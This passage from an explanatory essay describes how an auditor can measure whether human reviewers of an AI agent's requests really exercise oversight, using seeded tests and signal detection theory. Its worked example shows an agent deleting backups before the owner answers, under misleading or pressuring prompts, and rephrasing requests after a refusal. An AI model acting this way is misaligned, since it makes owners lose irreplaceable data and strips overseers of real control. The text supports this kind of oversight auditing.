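In a seeded test, the software places a known bad request among ordinary ones and records whether the reviewer refuses it. Airports do something similar when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

A reviewer who refuses everything would pass every such test, so the auditor also needs to know how often the reviewer refuses good requests. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each request seems dangerous to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer refuses any request that passes a personal cut-off. It also assumes that bad requests seem more dangerous on average, but that some good requests seem more dangerous than some bad ones.

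Let *H* be the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses and *F* the share of good ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The value *d′* ("d prime") measures how well the reviewer tells bad requests from good ones. It is zero for anyone who refuses both at the same rate, however high that rate is. The value *c* measures the reviewer's cut-off for refusing, and a positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards approving.

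In Hossain and colleagues' study, *d′* for the plain prompt is *z*(45.0%) − *z*(8.3%) = −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.3. For the ledger, *d′* is *z*(75.8%) − *z*(14.2%) = 0.70 + 1.07, or about 1.8.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused (*H*) | Legitimate requests refused (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Exact tool inputs added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
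| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with the ledger were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, but they were also more willing to refuse. The formula can separate these effects. If reviewers with the plain prompt had only become more willing to refuse, until they refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, they would have refused about 57% of unsafe ones. Greater willingness to refuse therefore accounts for roughly 12 points of the 31-point increase in refusals of unsafe requests, and better discrimination accounts for the other 19.

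The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in *d′* runs from about 0 to 1.1 if every decision is treated as independent. The real uncertainty is greater because each participant made 12 decisions.

A detection rate can't be interpreted this way without the matching *F*. If Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones, their *d′* was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of both, their *d′* was zero, which means they were refusing at random.

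The acceptable number of errors depends on how much harm each one does, so no single value of *d′* can serve as a pass mark. A *d′* of 1.8 may be plenty for renaming files but far too low for deleting the only copies of them.

One person's results also can't give a reliable miss rate quickly. Suppose the owner refuses all five seeded requests. A reviewer who misses 45% of bad requests would still refuse all five about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. Thirty refusals in a row would rule out a miss rate above about 10%, but 30 tests might take a small firm years. Developers should therefore pool results from many users to judge a screen's design, and use one person's results only as a warning sign.

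The auditor also has to be right about which requests are bad. In Turan's study, the majority label from the three reviewer roles matched Turan's own for only 74% of the actions. A seeded request should therefore break a restriction that the principal stated, not just be unusual. For example, the agent could ask to delete ledgers after the owner said to keep everything for the audit.

### Ethics and side effects of seeded tests

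A seeded test briefly deceives the reviewer, so reviewers should know in advance that tests happen, though not when, and the software should tell them right after each one that it was a test. Advance notice will probably make reviewers more careful, so the results may overstate how careful they would be without it, but the extra care is also useful.

The EDPS recommends regularly injecting anomalies, provided the tests neither impair reviewers' performance nor affect individuals. Approving a fake request must have no effect. Refusing one can also do damage if the software has shown it in place of a real request, because the refusal may block a legitimate step. The software should then show the real request. It should also keep the test out of the text that the agent reads, or the agent may treat the refusal as a new instruction.

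Testing reviewers with fake bad requests takes attention away from real ones, so a firm whose reviewers are already overloaded should reduce the number of requests before it starts testing. Tests also make bad requests more common, which can make reviewers better at catching them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who sees a fake bad request every day may therefore do better than one who sees a real one once a year, and the test score would overstate how well reviewers do when bad requests are rare.

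Reviewers may also come to assume that any alarming request is a test, so someone who refuses a real attempt to steal data may not report it. Promptly telling reviewers when a request they refused was a test helps, because if they hear nothing, they know the request was real.

Using the results to punish people would be a mistake. The EDPS checklist calls for systemic reviews after failures instead of scapegoating. An employer who disciplines staff for failing these tests gives them a reason to refuse everything, and sets them up in advance as a moral crumple zone. Feedback without punishment might improve performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain some of the gain.

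### Whether another answer or layout would have mattered

Seeded tests measure the reviewer, but even a perfect reviewer provides no oversight if refusals have no effect. The auditor should therefore also check whether a refusal changes what happens. The best way is to refuse a request in a copy of the account and watch what the agent does next. If the agent asked to delete files, for example, they should still be there an hour later, and the agent should not have overwritten them instead or asked again in different words.

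Software is only part of this test. Polish advisers had a working override, but some managers forbade them to use it. The auditor should look for real refusals in the records and find out what happened to the people who made them. If nobody has ever refused, the auditor can't tell whether refusing is safe.

The auditor should also ask whether the person would have answered differently if the request had been laid out differently. No one can answer the same request for the first time twice, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. In Hossain and colleagues' study, unsafe approvals were 56% lower with the ledger than with the plain prompt. If no one approved an unsafe request with the ledger that they would have refused with the plain prompt, then 56% of the plain prompt's unsafe approvals depended on how little it showed.

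A developer can better estimate how often individual users' approvals depend on the screen's layout by asking some users again before the agent acts. Suppose 6% of approvals become refusals when users see the identical screen a day later, and 20% do when they see a neutral screen with the same facts. The 6% accounts for people who change their minds for other reasons, so the remaining 14 percentage points are approvals that probably depended on the layout.

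### Auditing the request to delete old-backups

Suppose the firm's outside accountant audits the deletion. The log reads "approved by user" for all six versions of the request, so the accountant sets it aside and takes four steps:

1. Compare the screen that the owner saw with the command that the agent ran.
2. Compare the time of the owner's answer with the time of the first deletion.
3. Refuse the request in a copy of the account and check that the files survive.
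4. Compare the owner's answer with answers to a neutral layout and to seeded requests.

| Version | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up old files?" | The owner opened the full file list before answering and knew that the deletion was permanent | The owner saw only those four words |
| "Yes" preselected, three screens to refuse | The owner gave the same answer on a screen with equal buttons before the agent acted | The owner switched to "Keep the ledgers and delete the rest" |
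| Deletion in ten minutes unless the owner objects | An earlier instruction from the owner allowed permanent deletions after unanswered notices of this length | The agent deleted the folder at 3:10 and the owner opened the message at 3:25 |
| Half the backups already gone | A complete copy existed, so a "no" would have brought everything back | The deleted half was unrecoverable when the owner answered |
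| Accurate request, forty-first that afternoon | The owner had time to read it, knew what would disappear, and refuses seeded requests late in the day | The owner answered within a second |
| Last week's "clean up" | The earlier request named this account and permanent deletion, and nothing relevant had changed | The earlier request concerned installers on the shared drive |

In the example, all six requests fail. Only the forty-first passes the first three steps, since its screen was accurate, the answer came before the deletion, and a refusal would have saved the files. It fails because the timing of the answer shows that the owner didn't read the request. A good record on seeded tests wouldn't change this result, because it shows only what the owner usually does.

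The accountant can't collect all of this evidence afterwards. An owner who has just lost the ledgers will probably say they would have refused if the screen had been neutral, whether or not that is true. The software has to save the screen and the times as they occur, and the firm has to practise refusing requests before it needs to refuse a real one.
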